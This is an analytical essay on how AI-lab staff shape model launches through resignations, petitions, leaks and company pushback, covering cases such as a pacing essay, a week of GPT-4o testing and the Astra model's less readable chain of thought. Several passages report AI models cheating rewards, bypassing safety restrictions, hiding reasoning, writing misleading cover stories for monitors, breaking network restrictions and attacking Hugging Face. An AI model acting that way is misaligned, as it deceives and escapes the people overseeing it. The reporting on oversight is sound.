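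Zoë Hitzig came closest to criticising a named launch. She left OpenAI the week it began testing adverts in ChatGPT and set out her objections in The New York Times. Her complaint had an obvious remedy, since a company can postpone or drop an advertising scheme, but by the time it appeared OpenAI would have had to withdraw a test it had already started. She also had to compete for attention, as Tech Brew counted at least four prominent departures from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in about a week.

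Jacob Coxon reached a far larger audience. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. On 8 September he wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Two days later his post had more than 150 million views, according to Fortune (2026). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* credited him in a headline with propelling AI risk "into the public eye".

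Coxon was hard to dismiss as self-interested. He had worked at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before his shares there would have vested, although he still owned shares in OpenAI, according to Axios' *Scoop*. He was also leaving the industry, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, so he was not promoting a new employer. But four months is a short time to judge a company, and he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he feared that the pressure to race would make it cut corners later.

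He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood them but were "locked in a race to get there first", as Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). He also urged other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He objected to the race itself, so neither company could have addressed his objection by postponing one model.

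Two people still at Anthropic then backed much of what he had written. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned. Nolan saw their support as the main difference from earlier resignations.

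According to Fortune (2026), people more senior than Coxon had given much the same warning at least four times since 2023, but the size of the audience and the political mood had changed. The audience for a resignation therefore depends heavily on things that the person resigning cannot control, and someone who leaves hoping to repeat Coxon's success will probably reach far fewer people.

David Robinson helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches during his three and a half years at the company, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He left in late September and published an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October criticizing "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems appear. Robinson wanted companies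 to adopt precautions closer to those in nuclear power and aviation before building more capable systems.

Robinson criticised the method behind every launch. This is more useful to a reformer than a general warning but much harder to act on, because a company that adopted nuclear standards would have to delay nearly all its models. OpenAI replied that it already paused training or held models back when it needed to slow down. It also said that it was strengthening its monitoring of AI during training and working more with independent evaluators, according to Geo News (2026). Robinson's essay did not prompt the promise to admit evaluators, which Altman had made three weeks earlier in response to Anthropic.

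### Coxon's post and Amodei's essay

On 12 September, four days after Coxon's post, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower progress in AI (Amodei, 2026). He proposed three steps, which did not have to happen strictly in order. First, each leading AI company would admit a permanent team of outside evaluators, with access similar to an employee's, to check whether it follows its own safety practices and to report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

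Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators. They would have desks, passes and company laptops, and could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). Anthropic could remove sensitive information but not remove a finding because it was unfavourable.

The timing is the most obvious reason to think that Coxon had something to do with it. Anthropic was facing intense media coverage of his resignation, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026). Infobae found that Amodei repeated Coxon's diagnosis point by point without naming him, and differed only over what to do about it. Amodei also had reason to reassure his staff and potential investors, because one of his senior researchers had just said publicly that the company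 had no plan for its central safety problem, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares.

Amodei gave two other reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, which he took as a warning about what a more capable group of agents could do. He wrote that he had changed his mind over "the last few months", so by his account the change began well before 8 September. In June he had already complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions were far too slow for AI.

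Rivals were also discussing pacing. Altman said it had been a main topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The planned share sale could also have influenced Amodei, independently of Coxon. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto noted that some readers took the essay for marketing ahead of the listing.

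Four days is enough time to write a 3,800-word essay but very little time to decide to give outsiders permanent access to a company, so Amodei probably settled on the substance before Coxon resigned. Coxon very likely enlarged the essay's audience and may have influenced when Amodei published it. Alberto thought the essay would be well received partly because others had prepared readers for it. Dated drafts, or Anthropic's correspondence with prospective evaluators, could show whether the resignation had any further effect.

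Even a proven link would not show that Coxon had changed a launch. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Infobae observed that admitting evaluators lets others verify what Anthropic does but does not slow the company down. Limits on the rate of progress depended on rivals and governments. Altman also promised to admit evaluators, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". But Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that neither had endorsed the whole plan. President Trump rejected a slowdown, according to Alberto.

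The evaluators could still affect later launches indirectly, by making the public more likely to learn of warnings that executives overruled. This would give staff some leverage without having to leak or resign.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Some of the pressure on Amodei came from serving staff. In his essay, he linked the phrase "pacing the frontier" to the website of their July petition to Washington, the open letter described earlier. They asked the government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in *How to pace the US frontier* by AI Futures Project, a research group. The group takes pacing to mean controlling when developers in a country, or worldwide, may build AI above a given level of capability.

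By September the letter had more than 1,300 signatories, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, according to Nolan. The number at each company matters more than the total, because a company can lose only its own staff. Unlike OpenAI's staff in November 2023, the signatories made no threats.

Their demand was also easy for an employer to accept. It was addressed to governments and concerned tools for slowing AI development, not the release date of any model, so a company can support it and still launch its next model on schedule. An international system would also bind rivals, which removes the main commercial objection to a delay. Amodei adopted the letter's phrase and much of its argument within two months, and Altman agreed with him about the need for pacing.

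A letter that employers are happy to support puts little pressure on a launch, since it makes no option less attractive to the people who decide. It might even help executives if they can cite it as proof that they share their employees' concerns. But executives may also endorse a demand to avoid a public argument with their own researchers, in which case the pressure has worked. To tell these cases apart, an outsider would need to know whether the executives held this view before staff began collecting signatures, and whether they later gave up anything for it.

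The letter could become more useful over time. Once a chief executive has said the industry must slow down, staff can quote him when he wants to rush a release. Signatories also learn who agrees with them, at their own company and at its rivals, and an organiser would approach those people first about a joint pledge to resign. But people who signed with their boss's support may not be willing to sign a letter he opposes.

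### Whether to stay or leave

People who agree about the danger disagree about whether to work at these companies. Leike told OpenAI's staff that he was counting on them to change its culture, which they could do only by staying. Coxon urged them to reconsider their work. Leike had also moved to Anthropic, a company he presumably trusted more, where he could continue his research. Two years later Coxon left Anthropic because he thought it was in the same race.

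One argument for leaving is that a resignation attracts attention, because it gives journalists a story about a person, and the sacrifice makes the warning more believable. Former staff can also say things that would get a serving employee into trouble, if the agreements they signed allow it. Some people leave because objecting internally has stopped working. Robinson wrote that he should have stayed to fight for a fundamental change, but that the pace inside OpenAI made this next to impossible, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. Kokotajlo told Goldman that he regretted not leaving sooner.

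Defenders of staying reply that Hubinger and Marks got attention without resigning. Their posts carried weight because they still worked on safety at Anthropic and knew its current plans. But staff elsewhere can't assume they could do the same, because few employers would tolerate a senior researcher telling the public that the company might help to kill everyone. Such candour can also count against the people who stay. The writer and computer scientist Cal Newport found the responses to Coxon more shocking than his resignation (Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*). Marks said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Coxon also described these motives but no longer accepted them as a reason to stay.

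Critics who leave lose access to new models and test results. Robinson's knowledge of OpenAI's launches will be out of date after a few more of them, whereas a tester who stays will see the next result before the public does. In *Openness on OpenAI*, Aaronson, a computer scientist on a two-year leave at OpenAI and a member of the Superalignment team, made a practical case for staying after Leike left. He had only a few months remaining and thought he should spend them on safety, for example by helping to bring watermarking (a hidden signal that marks text as written by AI) into use.

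Small chances to influence a launch add up for someone who stays. Suppose a tester has a 2% chance of improving any given launch by objecting internally. Over 12 launches, as many as Robinson covered, she has about a 22% chance of improving at least one. Resigning publicly would have to offer better odds or a much larger improvement. If her managers stop listening and her chance falls to 0.5% per launch, the total drops to about 6%, and leaving starts to look better. These figures are invented, but they suggest that someone deciding whether to resign should give more weight to how much her objections still count inside the company than to how worried she is.

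An employee who saves her resignation for a launch that really matters may never find an obvious moment, since each launch can look only slightly worse than the last. Some defenders of staying recommend waiting because a person can resign from a company only once, but a critic can keep speaking out after resigning. After leaving in April 2024, Kokotajlo signed the "Right to Warn" letter in June, wrote to Wiener in August and kept giving interviews. These later interventions relied less on new information about OpenAI than on the credibility he had gained by working there and giving up equity to leave.

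The most serious argument against resigning is that the people who remain are less likely to object. If 10 of 30 safety staff would oppose a risky launch and eight of those 10 resign, only two opponents are left among 22 people. Executives may then mistake silence for agreement. Kokotajlo warned of something similar at OpenAI, where he thought majority opinion and staff incentives shaped which views seemed reasonable.

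People who favour leaving answer that critics who stay may have no influence anyway, and that their presence can make a company look more careful than it is. Kokotajlo told Goldman that after OpenAI dissolved Leike's team, some of its members moved to other teams where they could continue similar work, but this doesn't show that they had any say over launches. A company can also hire new safety staff, who may object just as strongly once they have seen a few test results. How much is lost when critics leave therefore depends a good deal on whom the company hires next and whether it listens to them, which the people resigning can't control.

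## Leaks and the expectation of leaks

Unlike people who resign in protest, people who leak can keep their jobs and their access to test results, as long as nobody identifies them.

### Leaks, threats and expectations

Executives respond differently to a past leak, a threat to leak, and the company's own belief that a bad decision would become known. That belief is probably the most useful of the three to staff. In the earlier example, with a gain of 10 and a harm of 6, a one-in-four chance of losing 20 to a leak was enough to make executives wait.

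Suppose instead that the leak happened a week before the launch. The company will suffer 17 of the loss of 20 whether or not it launches, and only the other 3 depends on its decision. The harm from launching is now 9, which is less than the gain, so executives launch. An actual leak can therefore give staff less leverage than a possible one. It gives them more if most of the damage would come from launching after the article appeared, for example because customers would refuse a model they had just read was unsafe.

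Executives can act on this expectation without anybody breaking a rule. Managers sometimes ask themselves how a decision would look on the front page of a newspaper, and a safety researcher can ask them the same question in a meeting. But, as with public criticism, the expectation gives executives a reason to wait only if waiting makes a hostile story less likely. If they see a 25% chance of a hostile story after launching now and a 20% chance after waiting, waiting reduces their expected loss by only 1, so they launch. Staff who leak about everything therefore have little influence over a launch decision, because waiting barely lowers the chance of a hostile story.

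The chance of a leak also rises with the number of people who know. If 200 employees read one of Anthropic's Risk Reports and each had a 0.5% chance of leaking an indefensible decision, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63%. With ten readers, it would be about 5%. Circulating findings widely makes them harder to ignore, but executives who want to reduce the risk of a leak can restrict circulation instead of improving the decision.

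An explicit threat to leak is the weakest of these on legal and moral grounds. If a researcher tells her manager that she will go to a newspaper unless the company delays a model, she gives up her anonymity. She also gives the company evidence that she intends to break her confidentiality agreement, and time to cut off her access, dismiss her or go to court. If she asks for something for herself, such as money or a promotion, the threat may be blackmail. Whistleblower laws generally don't protect bargaining over whether to make a report.

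An employee who threatens to leak unless a launch is delayed raises a moral problem, because she is offering silence in exchange for the delay. She should not offer to hide a danger the public needs to know about, and she has little excuse for revealing one it doesn't. She could answer that a delay protects people better than an article does. That is fair if the delay would fix the fault, but she alone would still be judging what everyone else may learn. Telling her manager that the decision will probably become public is easier to defend because it is a prediction, but a manager who suspects her of talking to reporters may take it as a threat.

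### GPT-4o's week of testing

How much a leak can change depends on what the company can still alter when the leak is published. The Washington Post's account of the safety tests on GPT-4o appeared in July 2024, two months after OpenAI presented the model. Its main sources were three people who asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation, according to the reprint in the Sun Journal. They said the safety team was under pressure to rush through a new testing procedure, meant to prevent catastrophic harm, to meet a May deadline set by OpenAI's leaders. The testers fitted the work into a single week despite complaints from employees.

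Before testing began, OpenAI invited staff to a party to celebrate the launch, and one source complained that leaders had planned it "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". Employees expected the model to pass, so they objected mainly to how little the result seemed to matter.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners", though the launch had been stressful, and that it had initially held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. A member of the Preparedness team, speaking anonymously on the company's behalf, said a week had been enough to complete the tests but agreed that the schedule had been "squeezed". He said he had foreseen the problem in April and agreed a fallback plan with senior managers, including Mira Murati. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that his team had already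 tested. The team rehearsed the tests, arranged for human evaluators in several cities at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results.

The fallback plan counts in the company's favour because it meant the test results could affect what OpenAI released. It also suggests that executives were more willing to change the model than the launch date. An article in late April might have given the testers another week or two, because executives would have had to defend the party and the schedule before the launch. The article came out in July, too late to affect that launch.

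The account could still influence later launches. Held said OpenAI had committed to allowing more time in future, and the Preparedness representative said the team was rethinking its whole approach. He described this as a lesson from the launch itself: "After that, we said, 'Let's not do it again.'" If so, the company had drawn that conclusion before the newspaper published anything, although saying so publicly made a repeat more embarrassing.

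The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. If the report was right, the commitment to allow more time had lasted less than a year. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the company's safety practices "continue to be really rigorous" and suggested that such descriptions were not very fair. The following week OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Similar complaints continued, and in August 2026, weeks after the breach of Hugging Face, Wired reported on pressure to ship.

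### Astra's less readable reasoning

On 1 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* revealed how OpenAI had built Astra, its next flagship model. The same day, OpenAI announced that it would soon release Astra broadly, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The release began two days later.

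The leak concerned the notes an AI model writes to itself while working on a problem, known as its chain of thought. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares them to the working a person jots down during a hard calculation. A model can do only so much computation in one step, so it writes down an intermediate result and reads it back. Safety staff also read the notes to catch models planning to cheat or deceive. The notes are an incomplete record of what happens inside the model, but companies have few better ways to supervise it.

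Astra needs fewer notes because it uses a technique called recurrent depth. A conventional language model passes information forward through a series of layers and then produces a token, which is a word or part of one. With recurrent depth, the model sends information from a later layer back to an earlier one and repeats some layers before producing a token. Understanding AI gives the example of a 100-layer model that runs through its layers twice. It might reason nearly as well as a 200-layer model while using less memory, which makes it cheaper to run, but it also does more of its reasoning where nobody can read it.

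The Information attributed its account to an anonymous source "with knowledge of Astra's development", as quoted by Hashim. The article was fairly measured; according to Infobae's *Por qué Astra, la nueva IA de OpenAi, preocupa a expertos* (2026), The Information described OpenAI's use of the technique as limited and expected Astra's chain of thought to remain legible.

Outside researchers reacted much more strongly. Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the news, if true, might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Kahn (2026) reported in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network think tank, told Kahn that investigators had pieced together the Hugging Face attack largely by reading the models' chains of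 thought.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied on X that the company cared deeply about monitoring the chain of thought. He said the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. GPT-4, a model from 2023, could do little in one step, so if he is right, Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning. Pachocki did not deny that OpenAI had used recurrence, and he and several colleagues accused The Information of causing undue alarm. OpenAI also said that Astra wrote out its reasoning less often than earlier models but that this was unintentional, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026).

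The leak did not visibly delay Astra. OpenAI acknowledged the same loss of readable reasoning in the safety overview it published with the model, so The Information had revealed part of the finding only two days early. The article's main addition was to name the technique, which drew far more attention to the problem than a passage in a long safety document probably would have.

Two days was also far too short for what the critics wanted. A company can add a week of testing shortly before a launch, but it chooses a model's architecture before training begins, and changing it later means training a new model. Anyone who wanted to keep recurrent depth out of Astra would have had to persuade or pressure executives months earlier, when few outsiders would have understood why the choice mattered.

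Several experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since OpenAI and its rivals might use more recurrence in later models. If the leak has any effect, it should therefore be on those models. Pachocki said publicly that strengthening chain-of-thought monitoring was a core goal of OpenAI's research, and within days he published an essay on why it was necessary and difficult. Staff who object to a more opaque successor can now quote him. But they also have more reason to be careful, because rumours spread inside OpenAI that the three safety researchers it dismissed in October had tipped off The Information. The researchers denied this.

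### Doubts about models nobody has released

The Axios report of 24 November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), reached the public at a much earlier stage. It drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies had models far more powerful than those on sale, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely.

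Developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests. The sources said that more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating, including by bypassing safety restrictions, and that the most advanced models had sometimes hidden their reasoning entirely or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could solve these problems. Others wanted the companies to stop training new models, and there was a debate about keeping the best ones for internal use.

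OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that a model can be dangerous even if the company never releases it, and that Anthropic might accept costly delays, as it had already postponed training a recent model. In the replies Mills quoted, neither company disputed what the sources had said about the models. Employees also told her they feared that executives would put profit before safety, and the companies' general assurances could do little to disprove this.

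Neither company had announced a release to postpone. The next day, unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026) pointed out that the discussions were not a formal decision by either company to stop developing or releasing models. The best time for a leak is before a release is announced, because executives have not yet promised customers a date and can choose caution without appearing to retreat. But staff also find it hardest to say what they want at that stage. The testers in the GPT-4o case needed more than a week, whereas Mills's sources disagreed about whether the companies should fix the models, keep them internal or stop training, so an executive could satisfy some of them and ignore the rest.

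The article cannot have caused the measures OpenAI published on 18 November, which included isolating the training of its most advanced models from the internet and assessing risks at several stages of development. Executives may have known by then that a reporter was calling their staff, since two dozen conversations are hard to keep secret, but an incident in September is enough to explain the measures. A research model had broken through its network restrictions, and OpenAI had halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

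Representative Greg Casar of Texas quickly responded that the public deserved to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii called it "absolutely indefensible" to put off action until the following year, according to IBTimes UK. In premarket trading the same day, Anthropic's shares fell below their IPO price for the first time. The fall may have been unrelated to the Axios report. But Anthropic was by then a listed company, and its executives had to consider that investors can react to a leak within minutes, while legislators would need months to act.

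### When anyone can decide to leak

Each of these reports required somebody to decide that colleagues and managers were wrong to keep the matter inside the company. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe what can go wrong when any one of many well-meaning people can act alone. The group acts whenever its most enthusiastic member thinks it should, even if everyone else disagrees. That person is more likely than the others to have overestimated the benefits, much as the winner of an auction is likely to be the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

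Suppose 20 insiders know about a test result that should stay confidential, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a leak justified. The chance that all 20 judge correctly is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one gets it wrong is about 64%. With 100 insiders, that chance is above 99%.

Real insiders are less independent than this. They read the same documents and talk to each other, and if they always reached the same judgement, the chance of a mistaken leak would stay at 5%. In addition, many people who think a leak would be justified never contact a journalist. If only one in five of them did, the chance in the example would fall from 64% to about 18%. The curse is still a serious problem for companies with thousands of employees, because it takes only one person to leak.

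Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that people in this position take into account that others with the same information have not acted. They could discuss the matter with colleagues first, or do what most of them think best. In the example, a rule that nobody leaks until three of the 20 agree would reduce the chance of a mistaken leak from 64% to about 8%. The rule would seldom prevent a justified leak if each insider had a 30% chance of recognising that it was justified, because at least three would do so about 96% of the time. However, these insiders would have to find each other, and any colleague they approach might report them.

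Journalists provide a rough substitute by seeking several sources before publishing. The Post had three and Axios more than two dozen, while Hashim describes a single source for the Astra report. But sources who know each other may share a mistake, and an employee who brings a complaint to a reporter is likely to suggest colleagues who agree with it.

The curse also applies to launches. If five companies could each release an equally dangerous model, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging its model safe, there would be a 41% chance of at least one release. Anyone who worries about mistaken leaks for this reason should also worry about mistaken launches, which could do much more harm. Although a leak is itself a unilateral decision, one that made the most confident company hesitate would correct that company's unilateral decision to launch.

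The opposite failure is that everyone waits for somebody else. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed this in 1985 as the volunteer's dilemma. Everyone in a group benefits if at least one member acts, but whoever acts bears the burden of doing so. A person alone will act if the benefit to her outweighs that burden. In a larger group, each person hopes that another will act, and sometimes nobody does.

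Suppose that a leak is justified and that each insider values the result at twice the personal harm she would suffer by leaking. If she is the only one who knows, she leaks. If the insiders cannot coordinate, Diekmann's model predicts a 25% chance that nobody leaks when there are two of them and a 48% chance when there are 20. Each of the 20 has a less than 4% chance of leaking, because one of the other 19 might do it instead.

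Something like this may have happened with GPT-4o, since employees complained internally about OpenAI's rushed tests but no article appeared before the launch. They may simply have been afraid, or thought the model safe enough that a leak was not worth the risk. A company can suffer from both failures at once. Staff may pass on gossip that poses no risk to them, while the few people who have seen a test result that shows serious danger keep quiet because management could easily work out who had talked.

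### Objections to leaking

Leaks can expose trade secrets, which companies have a legitimate interest in protecting. The critics of Astra feared that rivals would copy recurrent depth, but the article that alerted these critics also revealed to rivals that OpenAI had found the method worth using. Defenders of the leak can answer that the method was no secret, since *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping et al., 2025) had already described it. Even so, it is useful to competitors to know that a method works in a leading commercial model. The Post's sources gave away a test schedule and a party invitation, which were of no use to a competitor. Staff can usually describe how a company reached a decision without describing how its model works, although this was hardly possible with Astra, because the design itself was the danger.

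Leaks can also harm security. An account of how a model escaped its restrictions might help somebody reproduce the escape, and a person who hands over documents loses control of them. Mills, as a reporter, avoided much of this risk by describing the unreleased models' behaviour in general terms and giving no instructions. But a leaker has to trust the reporter to be that careful, and the company has no say in it.

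Readers complain instead that they cannot check anonymous claims. Signing a name does not always solve this. When 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published the "Right to Warn" letter in June 2024, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed that they called OpenAI reckless without offering many details. The details that would make a warning convincing are often confidential and may identify whoever supplied them.

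Sources also choose what to tell reporters. If two dozen people say that "many employees" are worried, outsiders can't tell whether that means a tenth of the staff or most of it, and employees who are content seldom call a reporter. Some claims even flatter the company, because saying a model is too powerful to release implies that it is very capable.

Journalists reduce the problem because they know who their sources are and can compare accounts. For everyone else, the company's reply is often the best evidence. OpenAI's representative confirmed that the GPT-4o tests took one week, and Pachocki did not deny the claim about recurrence. The remaining disagreement was about whether a week was enough and how much recurrence was too much. Outsiders could not settle either question without the test results, so a leak of this kind is better evidence that a dispute exists than of who is right.

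Leaks probably do the most harm by making people inside the company less candid. Testers need to tell executives bluntly when a model has done something alarming, and executives need to think aloud about releasing it anyway. If they expect the conversation to reach the press, they may write less down, invite fewer people and exclude those known to worry about safety. A former employee told Obsolete that OpenAI's safety procedures were already "very siloed", so that it was hard to tell what the company had promised or who was working on it. The employee did not blame leaks for this, but the account shows what staff lose when information stops circulating. They cannot object to decisions they have not heard about, and justified leaks become less likely along with mistaken ones.

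Defenders of leaking reply that candour achieves little if executives listen politely and launch anyway. They point out that people usually leak after trying to object internally, as OpenAI's employees did over GPT-4o. On this view, a company that wants fewer leaks should act on more complaints. The argument is convincing for companies that ignore their staff, but it doesn't help one that listens carefully and still disagrees, because a single unconvinced employee can go to the press. Such a company can make leaking less tempting by publishing its reasons, including the objections it rejected, and by letting outside evaluators see the same test results as its own staff.

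## How companies push back: contracts, equity and dismissal

Companies can also discourage dissent more quickly than by publishing their reasons. They can make an employee's money depend on her silence, limit what she knows, search for leakers and dismiss people.

An employee deciding whether to criticise a launch can weigh what she hopes to achieve against what she might lose. Let *G* be the most she would pay for the good her criticism is likely to do, *r* the chance that the company punishes her for it, and *K* what the punishment would take from her. She speaks if

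*G* > *r* × *K*.

Unvested shares raise *K*, because an employee forfeits them if the company dismisses her. Most companies grant them to keep staff, not necessarily to deter dissent. A non-disparagement agreement, a contract term that forbids her to criticise the company, can keep her at risk after she leaves. It also weakens resignation threats, since an employee who can't explain why she left does less damage by leaving.

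Restricting access to information lowers *G*, because a critic who has not seen a test result can only voice a suspicion. A leak inquiry raises *r*. Dismissing someone removes one critic, but the effect on her colleagues' estimates of *r* may matter more.

These measures can work together when none would work alone. Suppose an employee values speaking out at $300,000 (*G*), would lose $2 million if punished (*K*), and sees a 5% chance of punishment (*r*). Her expected loss is $100,000, so she speaks. She still speaks if the company only restricts her access, which halves *G* to $150,000, or only opens a leak inquiry, which doubles *r* to 10% and her expected loss to $200,000. If the company does both, her expected loss exceeds *G* and she keeps quiet.

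### OpenAI's exit agreements

Employees normally keep their vested shares whatever they say about the company, which makes it easier to speak. OpenAI's exit agreements removed that security. On 17 May 2024, the day Leike published his criticisms, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company. The agreement also forbade them to reveal that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the promise could lose all their vested equity, which might be worth millions of dollars.

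People who signed the agreement could not mention it, so recruits had little chance of learning what they would face when they left. The public could also mistake a former employee's silence for contentment.

Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign when he resigned in April. He had lost confidence that OpenAI would "behave responsibly around the time of AGI", according to Transformer, and wanted to remain free to say so. He estimated that the equity made up at least 85% of his family's wealth, and The New York Times later valued it at about $1.7 million. If he had thought there was a one-in-five chance that OpenAI would cancel it, refusing to sign would have meant an expected loss of about $340,000. The clause could therefore silence people who believed OpenAI might use it, even if OpenAI never meant to.

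Sam Altman replied on X the day after the Vox article that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it, and that the company had already been revising its exit paperwork for about a month. On 22 May Vox published company documents that gave OpenAI wide powers to cancel equity or stop former employees from selling it. Some bore Altman's signature, though this does not prove that he had noticed those passages.

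On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It released them from their promise not to criticise the company, except where OpenAI had made the same promise in return, and removed that promise from its standard exit agreement.

The reversal took six days. It can be linked to the press disclosure more firmly than in most such episodes because Altman was responding directly to the article. If the revision had already begun, as he said, some change might have come anyway, and the disclosure probably mainly affected how quickly it came and whether it covered people who had already signed.

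Dropping the clause was a change of employment policy and a much easier concession for OpenAI than delaying a launch. It held back no product and gave rivals no advantage, while keeping the clause would have alarmed every employee with shares, including those with no worries about safety. The affair shows that exposure can make a company act quickly when the remedy is easy and most of the staff want it. Those conditions are usually missing when a safety team objects to a launch.

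In July, OpenAI whistleblowers told the US securities regulator that the company's severance and nondisclosure agreements were illegally restrictive, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove its not silencing staff* (2024). The reversal left ordinary confidentiality obligations in place, so former employees who could now criticize OpenAI still could not reveal test results that supported their criticism, the kind of information at issue in the later disputes.

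### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the Superalignment team, in April 2024. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* cited a report in The Information that the company had fired him and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaking after an internal investigation. The report did not make clear what they had allegedly leaked.

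Aschenbrenner gave his account in a podcast interview that June, and Transformer summarised it in *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. He said he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its models or most important technical secrets. He showed it to some colleagues and members of the leadership, who mostly called it helpful. A few weeks later, he said, the company suffered a major security incident, and he sent the memo to a couple of board members. The board pressed the leadership about security, and the human resources department gave him an official warning.

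Some months after that, OpenAI found that he had shared a document on safety and security with outside researchers (three, according to the Free Press Journal). By his account, the company objected to a line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028. He replied that he had removed anything sensitive and that OpenAI had already published a similar timeline. He also said that a lawyer had asked him whether he and his team were loyal to the company, and that OpenAI told him it was firing him rather than warning him because of the memo.

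OpenAI did not respond to Transformer's request for comment. A spokeswoman, Liz Bourgeois, told The New York Times in July that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure.

Retaliation means punishing an employee because he or she raised a concern. The test is what the company would have done to someone who broke the same rule but had never raised a concern. If that person would only have been warned, dismissing the employee is retaliation, even though he or she did break the rule. Aschenbrenner's dismissal fits this definition almost exactly if his account is accurate, but not if OpenAI's is, and no public document shows which is right.

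The case matters more because the memo went to board members. A company may reasonably want staff to approach their managers first, and Aschenbrenner says he did. If staff learn that writing to the board puts their jobs at risk, its members, who hold a formal veto, will hear mostly from the executives they are meant to check. In 2024, US senators asked OpenAI whether it had a non-retaliation policy of its own, since it required its suppliers to have one (Senator Schatz's office, *Letter to OpenAI*).

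### The dismissals of October 2026

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI and described their jobs in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak studied how well people can supervise a model by reading its chain of thought, and had tried to find out why this had become harder with Astra. He was also the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that OpenAI had let investigate the Hugging Face attack. Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, tested models for behaviour their developers did not intend and took part in the same investigation. Wang co-led the writing of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She also coined the term "pacing", which became popular through a petition signed by 394 OpenAI employees.

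None of them had hidden their worries. thezvi collected posts in which Balesni put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10%, and Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so. Korbak's post is some evidence that OpenAI had tolerated open criticism until then.

Their main internal campaign concerned the design of future models. The Wall Street Journal described it in an article that ran in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid models that reason for longer without writing anything down. Balesni posted it in an OpenAI chat channel whose two dozen members included the company's chief scientist. By August he and others had written a similar proposal, which he discussed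 with a board member and a senior executive. He says OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing the draft.

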